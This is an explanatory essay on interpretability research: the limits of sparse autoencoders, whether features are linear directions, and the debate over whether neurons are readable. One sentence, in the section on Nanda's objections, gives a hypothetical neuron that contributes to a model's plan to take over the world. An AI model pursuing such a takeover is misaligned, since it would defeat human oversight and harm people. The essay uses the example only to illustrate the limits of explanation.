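*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on latents with classifiers built on raw activations. The tests used conditions in which a dictionary of ready-made concepts ought to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making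 a model talk about a chosen concept, and asking for it in the prompt worked best. For detecting concepts, the best methods included one that subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma dictionaries, found that linear probes were better than autoencoders at spotting harmful requests when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. The team announced that it would give work on autoencoders a lower priority.

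Earlier evidence had favored the latents. Templeton and colleagues compared a few of them with directions made by subtracting activations on the same handful of examples. They couldn't interpret those directions from the text that activated them most, and in most cases couldn't steer the model with them. But they used very few examples, and said the comparison was weak evidence about how such methods perform in general.

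A probe has an unfair advantage in one sense, because it is trained to detect a chosen concept, while the autoencoder has to divide its latents among everything in the text. This can explain why a dictionary lacks the right latent, but it doesn't do much to explain why a latent that is present fails to activate on "short".

### Can an imperfect dictionary be good enough?

Defenders of the method mostly accept these findings but dispute what follows from them. *Position* (2025) urges researchers to use autoencoders "to discover unknowns", and separates this from detecting or changing concepts we already know. For known concepts, a probe or a prompt is the better tool, and most of the negative results concern this use. When we don't know what to look for, we have nothing to train a probe on. The paper counts a latent as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of one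 concept that people can describe in words. This standard doesn't require the network to use the latent as a unit.

The base64 latents are a good example of discovery. Of the three in the 4,096-latent dictionary, one responded mostly to letters and one mostly to digits, while the third had no obvious pattern. Bricken and colleagues eventually noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for that distinction, so a probe wouldn't have found it.

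Other defenders attribute the failures to a particular design. Absorption comes from applying one sparsity penalty to features at different levels of generality, so in 2025 Bussmann and colleagues trained nested dictionaries in which the smaller ones must reconstruct the activations on their own. This reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. *Tree SAE* (2026) continues this work with an autoencoder meant to learn the hierarchy itself. It uses the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues and adds a measure of compound latents, the average similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's. A high average is taken as a sign that several latents carry the same information.

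That last measure would give a lower score to a dictionary that faithfully copied a network in which related features have similar directions. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar effects on the output had similar directions, and thought that this reflected how the network stores related features. In the Wikipedia model of Prieto and colleagues, the directions for the months also overlapped, because the months occur together.

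The more general reply is that science often uses descriptions that aren't unique. A map can divide a country into counties or postcodes, and neither is wrong. This is a fair defence of dictionaries as tools, and Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. But it gives up the 2020 claim that features are a network's fundamental units, because a useful way of dividing something up need not reveal its fundamental units.

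### What a basic unit would have to be

If latents were fundamental units, there should be one right way to divide up the activations, or at least one clearly better than the rest. Latents do badly by this standard. A sparse autoencoder can recover features exactly when they are independent and the dictionary has the right size, as in the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues. In a real model, nobody knows the right size, and features often imply one another. The training loss is then lower for a wrong answer than for the right one, so more data or a longer search wouldn't help.

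The network would also have to use the latents, and they do best on this test. Many studies have found that removing or amplifying a latent changes the output in the way its label suggests. This evidence has two limits. First, when Templeton and colleagues amplified a latent, they added back the part of the activation that the dictionary had failed to explain, so that part still affected the output. Second, an effect doesn't show that the network treats the latent as one unit, because changing any direction that overlaps with something the network uses will have some effect. The "short" latent, for example, had a large effect on spelling because it contained a piece of another feature.

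Finally, the same network should give the same list of units each time. An overlap of about 30% is far more than chance could produce among directions in thousands of dimensions, but far too low for a list of basic units. Stability also varied between latents, and some, such as the one for base64, kept turning up wherever researchers looked.

These results show that the best-known method for listing a network's features doesn't do so reliably, but networks could still be made of features. Researchers could restrict their attention to the latents that recur across seeds, dictionary sizes and training methods, which are the most plausible candidates. They would still have to allow for errors that all these autoencoders share, such as absorption. A "starts with S" latent that skips "short" could appear in every dictionary and still be an artefact of the sparsity penalty.

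## Is every feature a direction?

A sparse autoencoder can only return directions, so if a network stores some features in another form, the autoencoder's dictionary will not list them correctly, however large or stable it is. The claim in *Zoom In* that features "correspond to directions" rules out such features, but researchers have meant different things by that claim.

### Reading, steering and adding

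The claim that the feature "this text is in French" is a direction could mean that a linear probe can read it, so that some weighted sum of the activations separates French texts from others. It could mean that adding a fixed vector to the activations makes the model write French. Or it could mean that the activation vector is a sum, and that French adds its own direction to that sum, multiplied by how strongly the feature is present.

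A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a probe may find a direction that correlates with French but that later layers don't use, so adding it would change nothing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates claims about whether a representation forms from claims about whether the model uses it.

The answer also depends on which property the researcher tests. The survey recounts experiments on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. A researcher who tested only black versus white might have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't represent the board linearly.

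Most people now call this claim the linear representation hypothesis. The survey distinguishes a strong form, that all features used by neural networks are represented by linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. One counterexample would refute the strong form, but no counterexample can refute the weak form because it allows exceptions. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that many of them assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes and autoencoders.

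### Weekdays in a circle

The best-known challenge comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They excluded any feature that some rotation splits into statistically independent parts, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. Points on a circle qualify because their coordinates depend on each other. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and if the horizontal one is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1.

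The researchers grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B.

They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems right and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the circles, the researchers moved the representation of one day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in that layer to its average. In early layers, this pushed the model toward the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 had the circles too, but it got only 8 weekday problems right, so having a circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

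The intervention shows that later layers use the circle to identify which day the prompt mentioned, but not that the models add by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. August counts as 8, the sum is 14, and the model then converts 14 to February. The model may therefore still add using periodic features, but the ones it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits base-10 addition, rather than every 12 as the months do.

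Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation slightly toward Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the representation along the circle, halfway to a neighbouring day, changed the model's predicted train time by at most about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

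They also tried prompts in which a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. The representation stayed in line with one of the days and moved toward the centre. If the arc between two days stood for a mixture of them, the representation should have moved along the arc. Each weekday thus behaves much like a single direction, with the angle giving the day and the length giving the confidence. Weekdays are discrete, though, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

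### Where circles come from

The weekday circle could therefore be described as either one feature with two dimensions or seven ordinary features whose directions share a plane. The toy model of Prieto and colleagues, which produced a circle of months by compressing lists of words, supports the second description. Prieto and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the raw word lists without a network. It gave the same circle, so the circle was already in the data.

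The circle also depended on how many dimensions the model had. Prieto and colleagues trained models on twelve artificial features, each correlated with its neighbours in a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the model arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it stored them as opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each its own dimension. A circle like this reflects the data and the width of the layer, and its features can still be one-dimensional.

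Correlations can't explain every circle. Networks trained on modular addition, such as clock arithmetic, place numbers on circles even when each pair of numbers appears only once, so that no two numbers are correlated. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, such as the word "December", from value-coding features, which carry a quantity, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle.

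To demonstrate the second kind, they trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Linear probes on its internal representations recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the few dimensions that carried the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed just those dimensions.

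Value-coding features are still linear in one sense, since one weighted sum of the activations gives the sine of the angle and another gives its cosine. But no weighted sum of the sine and cosine gives the angle, because the sum returns to its starting value after a full turn while the angle keeps rising. So the circle is a counterexample only if the feature is the angle, rather than its sine and cosine. Engels and colleagues similarly call their features linear in that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

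### The onion code

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents a counterexample that is harder to redescribe. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector. The researchers trained such networks to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. They expected the network to use a separate subspace for each position in the sequence.

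The smallest networks instead seemed to store each symbol at a size that depended on its position, like the layers of an onion. In a one-dimensional version, let A be +1 and B be −1, and multiply the second symbol by 0.1 before adding it to the first. The sequences BB, BA, AB and AA then become −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. A decoder can recover the first symbol from the sign, subtract it, and recover the second from the sign of the remainder. But the second symbol alternates along the line (B, A, B, A), so no weighted sum with a single cut-off can identify it.

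Csordás and colleagues tested each hypothesis by editing the stored vector as if that hypothesis were true and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence. The table gives the share of successful edits for each vector size.

| Hypothesis behind the edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
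| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they had stored the symbols, and only the onion edits worked on them. This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis. It shows little about how common such codes are in language models, since the task was artificial and larger networks used linear subspaces. But most methods for testing representations look only for linear structure, so they would probably miss an onion code in a larger model.

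### What counts as a feature?

Whether these cases refute the 2020 claim depends on what "feature" means, and the meaning has changed. Olah and colleagues used the word both for properties of the input that people can put into words and for directions. After sparse autoencoders arrived, many papers began to call the autoencoders' latents features.

If a feature is an articulable property, the claim that every feature is a direction can fail. The second symbol in a sequence, for example, is easy to describe but had no direction of its own in the smallest recurrent networks. The weakness of this definition is that somebody has to propose the property and may choose the wrong one, as with the black and white pieces in Othello. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as starting from human concepts and looking for the parts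 of the network that match them. The alternative is to divide up the network first and then work out what each part does, which suits researchers who doubt that networks use human concepts.

The claim that every feature is a direction can't be false if features are defined as directions, or as whatever a sparse dictionary finds, because every latent comes with a direction. Engels and colleagues expect an autoencoder to cover a circle with many similar latents. Someone reading the latents one at a time would see several ordinary-looking features and could easily miss the circle.

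Lee and colleagues propose narrowing the claim to make it testable. Researchers would have to name the model, layer, feature, data and tolerated error, and say whether they claim that the representation exists or that the model uses it. By this standard, weekdays arranged on a circle can count as linearly represented, because a probe with one direction per day can identify all seven, with each day scoring highest along its own direction. The survey still lists the circle as a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, which treats a feature as a single direction.

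The drawback of this precision is that it splits the general claim into a very long list of local ones. A result for gender in one model implies nothing about gender in another model, or about any other feature in the same model.

### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, took the opposite approach and made a claim about the whole activation vector:

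f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the vector the model produces for a text x. Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one "atomic" feature, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. There may be far more features than dimensions, but at most K of them are active in any text. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon might activate features for tennis, for each player and for England. The theory also requires different sparse lists to produce different vectors. An idealised onion code breaks this rule, because the same symbol in two positions gives two features with the same direction.

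If the texts are varied enough to include every combination of K features, the atomic dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can rebuild every vector exactly with fewer active features per text, and a dictionary with fewer directions would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that, because latents vary so much between autoencoders, one could take this strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

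They attribute the variation to real dictionaries being too small. They prove that a small dictionary with the right sparsity still recovers the most common atoms, provided that these are sufficiently more common than all the atoms that don't fit combined. The guarantee is weak, because if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms sure to appear grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. Many more appeared in simulations.

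The researchers tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The first is that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a close match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. The second is that dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% of the directions from principal component analysis.

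The third prediction is that general features that disappear as a dictionary grows, through the splitting and absorption described earlier, should return when it grows further. For example, a dictionary with two latents for pets would do best with one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so no latent would respond to all pets. With three latents, it could represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. A latent for words starting with "a" did become worse and then better as the dictionaries grew, and across three hierarchies of concepts recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes. But the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest, so the sparsity setting was probably the main cause.

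Peng and colleagues also argue that atoms can produce circles and other curved shapes. If the activation of "winter" falls as that of "spring" rises, the sum of the two traces a curve, although each direction stays fixed. The directions needn't overlap, unlike in the toy model of the months. In the embedding models the team studied, small sets of latents reproduced the curved arrangements of dates and colours.

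These results are the best evidence so far that some dictionary features are stable, but they come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. The existing evidence from residual streams is less favourable, because Chanin and colleagues found absorption there. Peng and colleagues could answer that those dictionaries were still too small or had the wrong sparsity. In their theory, a latent that mixes several features is a "molecule", which a larger dictionary should eventually split. To test the third prediction fairly, researchers would need a way to choose the right sparsity before seeing which features reappear.

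## Were single neurons given up too soon?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to be the wrong place to look for features. If neurons were readable, many of the problems with dictionaries could be avoided, because a trained network's neurons don't change with a researcher's choice of dictionary size or sparsity penalty. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable, though he called the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He had co-written *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, so he was revising his own conclusions. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

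### The cat and car neuron

Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020 that neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and that it doesn't respond to anything these have in common. Their evidence for the second claim was feature visualization, which produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious shared property. The neuron became the most famous example of polysemanticity.

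*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron whose image grid he had seen hundreds of times. He looked at it again, spent a few seconds asking what one thing it might show, and decided that it was "a V-shape neuron" rather than "a cat and car neuron". Cat faces and the fronts of cars seen at an angle are both pointed.

If the neuron detects V shapes, it should fire on pointed things other than cats and cars. It fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), and on V-shaped flames and fox faces, according to IBTimes UK. It doesn't fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), and round shapes inhibit it.

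These results count against the 2020 description, because a neuron that detects cats and cars wouldn't be expected to respond to a pool table. But they don't show that the V shape explains everything. A V detector wouldn't need the eyes, whiskers and fur in the visualizations, and a full account would also have to explain the cat legs. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share, which is a weaker claim than that it detects V shapes in general. A general V detector should respond about as strongly to a plain V as to a cat's face, whereas a neuron that detects cats and cars by their V shape may also need fur or headlights. Showing the neuron plain Vs drawn on a blank background, as Cammarata did with drawn curves for the curve neurons, could test which description is right.

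He also reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If so, 4e:55 belongs to a family, like the curve neurons. He has withdrawn his interpretation of the car-and-dog circuit as well, because he found that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car.

### Recursive generalization

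Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron begins with one meaning, spreads during training to similar cases, and then spreads to cases similar to those. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The things grouped this way are similar or linked by a chain of similar things, whereas superposition would group unrelated things because they rarely interfere.

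Some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things only because the tools for studying them were poor. In a frontier language model, one researcher found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too. A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to fire on unrelated text until he noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat". His tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

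Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for the fact that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions with newer architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also varied the size over a 300-fold range and found that smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, less room led to more overlap between unrelated features.

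This is the essay's most important evidence on vision models, and it is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that none of the newer models they tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The two studies may be compatible, since Cammarata's most striking figure concerns one layer and Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons more widely. But Cammarata relied on judgements of whether a neuron was easy to interpret, while Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether people could predict what it would do. Running their test on his retrained networks would show whether the improvement is as large as he believes.

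Even if recursive generalization correctly explains how neurons acquire their meanings, it doesn't make every neuron easy to use. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is small, but the two have nothing visible in common, and someone who traces a weight into that neuron still has to work out which meaning the weight relates to. Cammarata recommends treating it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That is better than an arbitrary list, because someone who knows some of the meanings has a chance of guessing the others. But a milder form of the problem Olah and colleagues described remains, since a single weight can still stand for several connections.

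### Counting the neurons with one meaning

The essay's best-known figures concern neuron poles. The ReLU neurons of InceptionV1 are either off or positive, but neurons in most recent language models can also be strongly negative. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input x, using two sets of weights, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The SiLU function works much like a ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is close to zero when g·x is well below zero. The second factor, u·x, can have either sign. If g·x is 3 and u·x is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if u·x is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Each sign is called a pole, and quite different text can activate the two poles.

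In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. The share of whole neurons with one job must be lower. If the other 10% of poles were scattered at random, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have two jobs, one per pole.

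He also returned to GPT-2 XL and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one main meaning.

The 2026 figures and the 1.7% from the GPT-4 study of 2023 measure different things. The 2023 study counted neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict fairly well from one short description, which is not the same as having one meaning. The 2026 figures estimate how many main jobs a neuron or pole has, allowing for related offshoots, and were made with much better AI tools. Qwen3-32B is also a far larger and more recent model, and the audit counted poles rather than neurons. GPT-2 XL is the best comparison because its weights haven't changed, so the rise from 1.7% to about 70% must come entirely from the tools and the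 definition. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Cammarata acknowledges most of this. He says the share depends on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks, and on whether, say, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. The Titanic neuron also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. In small samples that he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, judging by strong activations.

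### Is "one main job" too loose?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. thezvi also warned against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, and noted that the most excited reactions came from people who don't work on interpretability.

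The definition matters most for weak activations. *Softmax Linear Units* had already qualified its neuron counts for this reason, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the effect more directly. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using few latents at a time. The study scored neurons and transcoder latents by how easily a judge could tell one unit's activating text from another's. It treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units, much as Cammarata does. Neurons scored about as well as latents on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range.

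The study also found that a neuron's broader activations form several clusters, each coherent on its own. Nanda could take this as evidence that neurons have several meanings, while Cammarata could call the clusters offshoots of one meaning. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know what a particular neuron's weak activations mean.

Nanda's other objection is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Dictionary latents would have the same problem, since a label for each unit doesn't explain what the units do in combination. Cammarata's answer is that explanations constrain one another, like the entries in a crossword,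 so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. He calls the most ambitious version of this claim highly speculative.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the most important principal components of AlexNet, a vision model, accounted for more of what the network does than its most important neurons. People in a user study also found the components easier to interpret. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata argues that old architectures produced unusually messy neurons.

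Other critics pointed out that the essay hasn't been peer reviewed, and Head Topics reports that Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, urged caution for this reason. Cammarata promised a technical paper, and he and four colleagues published it on 10 November as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable units of computation. Their tests include comparisons with random directions, which matter because Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions can look meaningful too. All five authors are at Goodfire, so independent researchers still need to repeat the work.

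### How many neurons does a computation need?

Readable neurons would be of limited use if every computation involved a huge number of them. Earlier work had concluded that circuits made of autoencoder latents were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did the comparison differently in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that this advantage disappeared. Their paper came out months before Cammarata's essay, and they presented it at ICML, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

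Researchers used gradients, which show how much the output would change if a given activation changed slightly, to estimate each neuron's contribution to a behaviour. They then ranked the neurons and checked how few could account for the behaviour. Two changes from earlier comparisons made that number smaller. They used a more accurate way of estimating contributions, and they measured the neurons inside the MLP layer instead of the entries of the vector that the layer writes to the residual stream. The second change is important because single entries of the residual stream have no special status, so the earlier "neurons" were arbitrary directions and had no reason to be sparse.

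Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb on a test of subject–verb agreement. On two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, they found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state. Changing those neurons' activations changed the answer. Unlike a learned dictionary, neurons need no extra training and leave no part of the layer's activation unexplained.

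Finding a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. A neuron with five meanings will show only the relevant one when the sentences test nothing but verb agreement. The tie with autoencoders is also as much evidence that autoencoders are weak as that neurons are strong. The transcoder study suggests that the tie arises partly because the two methods often pick out the same thing, since many transcoder latents matched an individual neuron in the same layer.

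The number of neurons grows quickly when the goal is to reproduce everything the model does. Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP layers, called experts. They kept only the most strongly active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. But the test kept every neuron in one expert that is always active. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

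inneratom-ai then ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same pattern held in the three other families of ordinary models, though in one of them the number rose only 1.4-fold.

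So a hundred neurons can be enough to explain a choice between two verb forms, but hundreds of thousands may be necessary to preserve a model's whole prediction for one token. This makes Nanda's worry about completeness more pressing, since a reader would have to combine a great many labels. It doesn't contradict Cammarata, because all of those neurons could be readable. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure, which would be a more direct test.

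### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Most of the evidence so far concerns what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what a neuron contributes to the output. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had developed much of the argument for abandoning neurons.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the text that activates it, and an automated description of when it fires didn't mention "John". But its effect on the output shows a single, obvious function.

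Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against one kind of arbitrary packing, but a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions, as people believed neuron 4e:55 did.

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen by their labels generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They therefore have the same disadvantage as autoencoder latents in detecting known concepts, but they need no additional training.

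### Telling the two explanations apart

Even if neurons turn out to be readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This fits the theoretical results, which allow a network to store far more features than a layer can compute with. It also fits the toy model, whose compressed vector resembles the stream and has no neurons. If she is right, Cammarata's results do little to weaken the case for studying directions in the residual stream.

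Either superposition or generalization could explain why neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars. Superposition would combine them because they rarely appear in the same place, and generalization would combine them because they share a V shape. The table shows four experiments that could separate the two explanations.

| Experiment | If superposition is the cause | If recursive generalization is the cause |
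| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a neuron through training | A new meaning can appear that is unrelated to the existing ones | Each new meaning is close to one that is already there |
| Train the same design with fewer neurons | Unrelated meanings start to share neurons | Neurons cover broader categories |
| Compare features that are similar but often occur together with ones that are unrelated and never do | Neurons combine the unrelated ones | Neurons combine the similar ones |
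| Trace the weights into a mixed neuron | Each meaning arrives through its own earlier neurons | The meanings arrive largely through shared ones, such as detectors of pointed shapes |

Cammarata has done versions of the first two and reports results that favour generalization. The third is probably the most informative, because only it varies similarity and co-occurrence separately. The fourth is already feasible for 4e:55, because circuits researchers have been tracing weights in InceptionV1 since 2020, but its result could be ambiguous, because two unrelated features might share some earlier neurons anyway.

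All four depend on someone judging whether two meanings are related, and people are good at finding connections once they look for them. Researchers could control for this by building artificial neurons, each the sum of two randomly chosen real neurons' activations, and mixing them with real ones. Judges would look for one main job in each neuron without knowing which were real. If they found one nearly as often in the artificial neurons, the 90% would mostly reflect the judges' skill at finding connections. If they rarely did, Nanda's objection that the definition is too loose would be much weaker.

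## Can an algorithm be read from a network's weights?

Readable neurons would settle only the first of the 2020 claims. The second was about connections, and Olah and colleagues believed that people could read whole algorithms off the weights. They had expected the weights in InceptionV1 to be messy and were surprised by how orderly many of them were.

### Curves and dog heads

The curve neurons in module 3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights joins each early detector to each later one. When both detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small or negative weights around it. An early detector responds to a short piece of curve, so the later neuron is excited when there is a short piece tangent to the larger curve at each point along it. Early detectors for the opposite orientation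 have negative weights at the same points, so a curve that bends the other way inhibits the neuron. The whole pattern rotates with the neuron's orientation, so someone who understands one curve circuit needs to learn little more to understand the other nine.

The handwritten version of this circuit came from a small Python program that Olah described in a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. The program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Edge detectors feed line detectors, line detectors feed early curve detectors, and both line and early curve detectors feed the full curve detectors. The network has about 50,000 parameters. The handwritten neurons that Cammarata and colleagues tested matched the natural ones on drawn curves of various radii and orientations, but were less robust to variations in colour and texture.

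The dog head circuit is deeper, spanning four layers. Its pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads mirror each other, and they inhibit each other at each step. Neurons at the end respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases". The weights in the last step also depend on position. The area that excites the final neuron extends to one side of the centre for left-facing heads and to the other side for right-facing heads, so that the snout is in the same place in both cases. The network could have used a much cruder method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

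If the pathways do what the weights suggest, removing one should affect only the recognition of animals facing one direction. Olah reported in his talk that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. The slides include no error rates, so it isn't clear how large or selective the effect was. Parts of a head can also influence the final neurons without going through either pathway.

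### Why it worked, and what the small weights might do

InceptionV1 was a good network to try this on. Feature visualization gave each neuron a picture that worked like a variable name, so a weight connected two things a person could recognise. Because the network is convolutional, the weights between two neurons form a small image. Symmetry cut the work on the curve circuit by a factor of about 50. Curve detectors are also only a few layers deep, so researchers could trace their inputs back to the pixels. Even so, Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, and most of the rest were in later layers.

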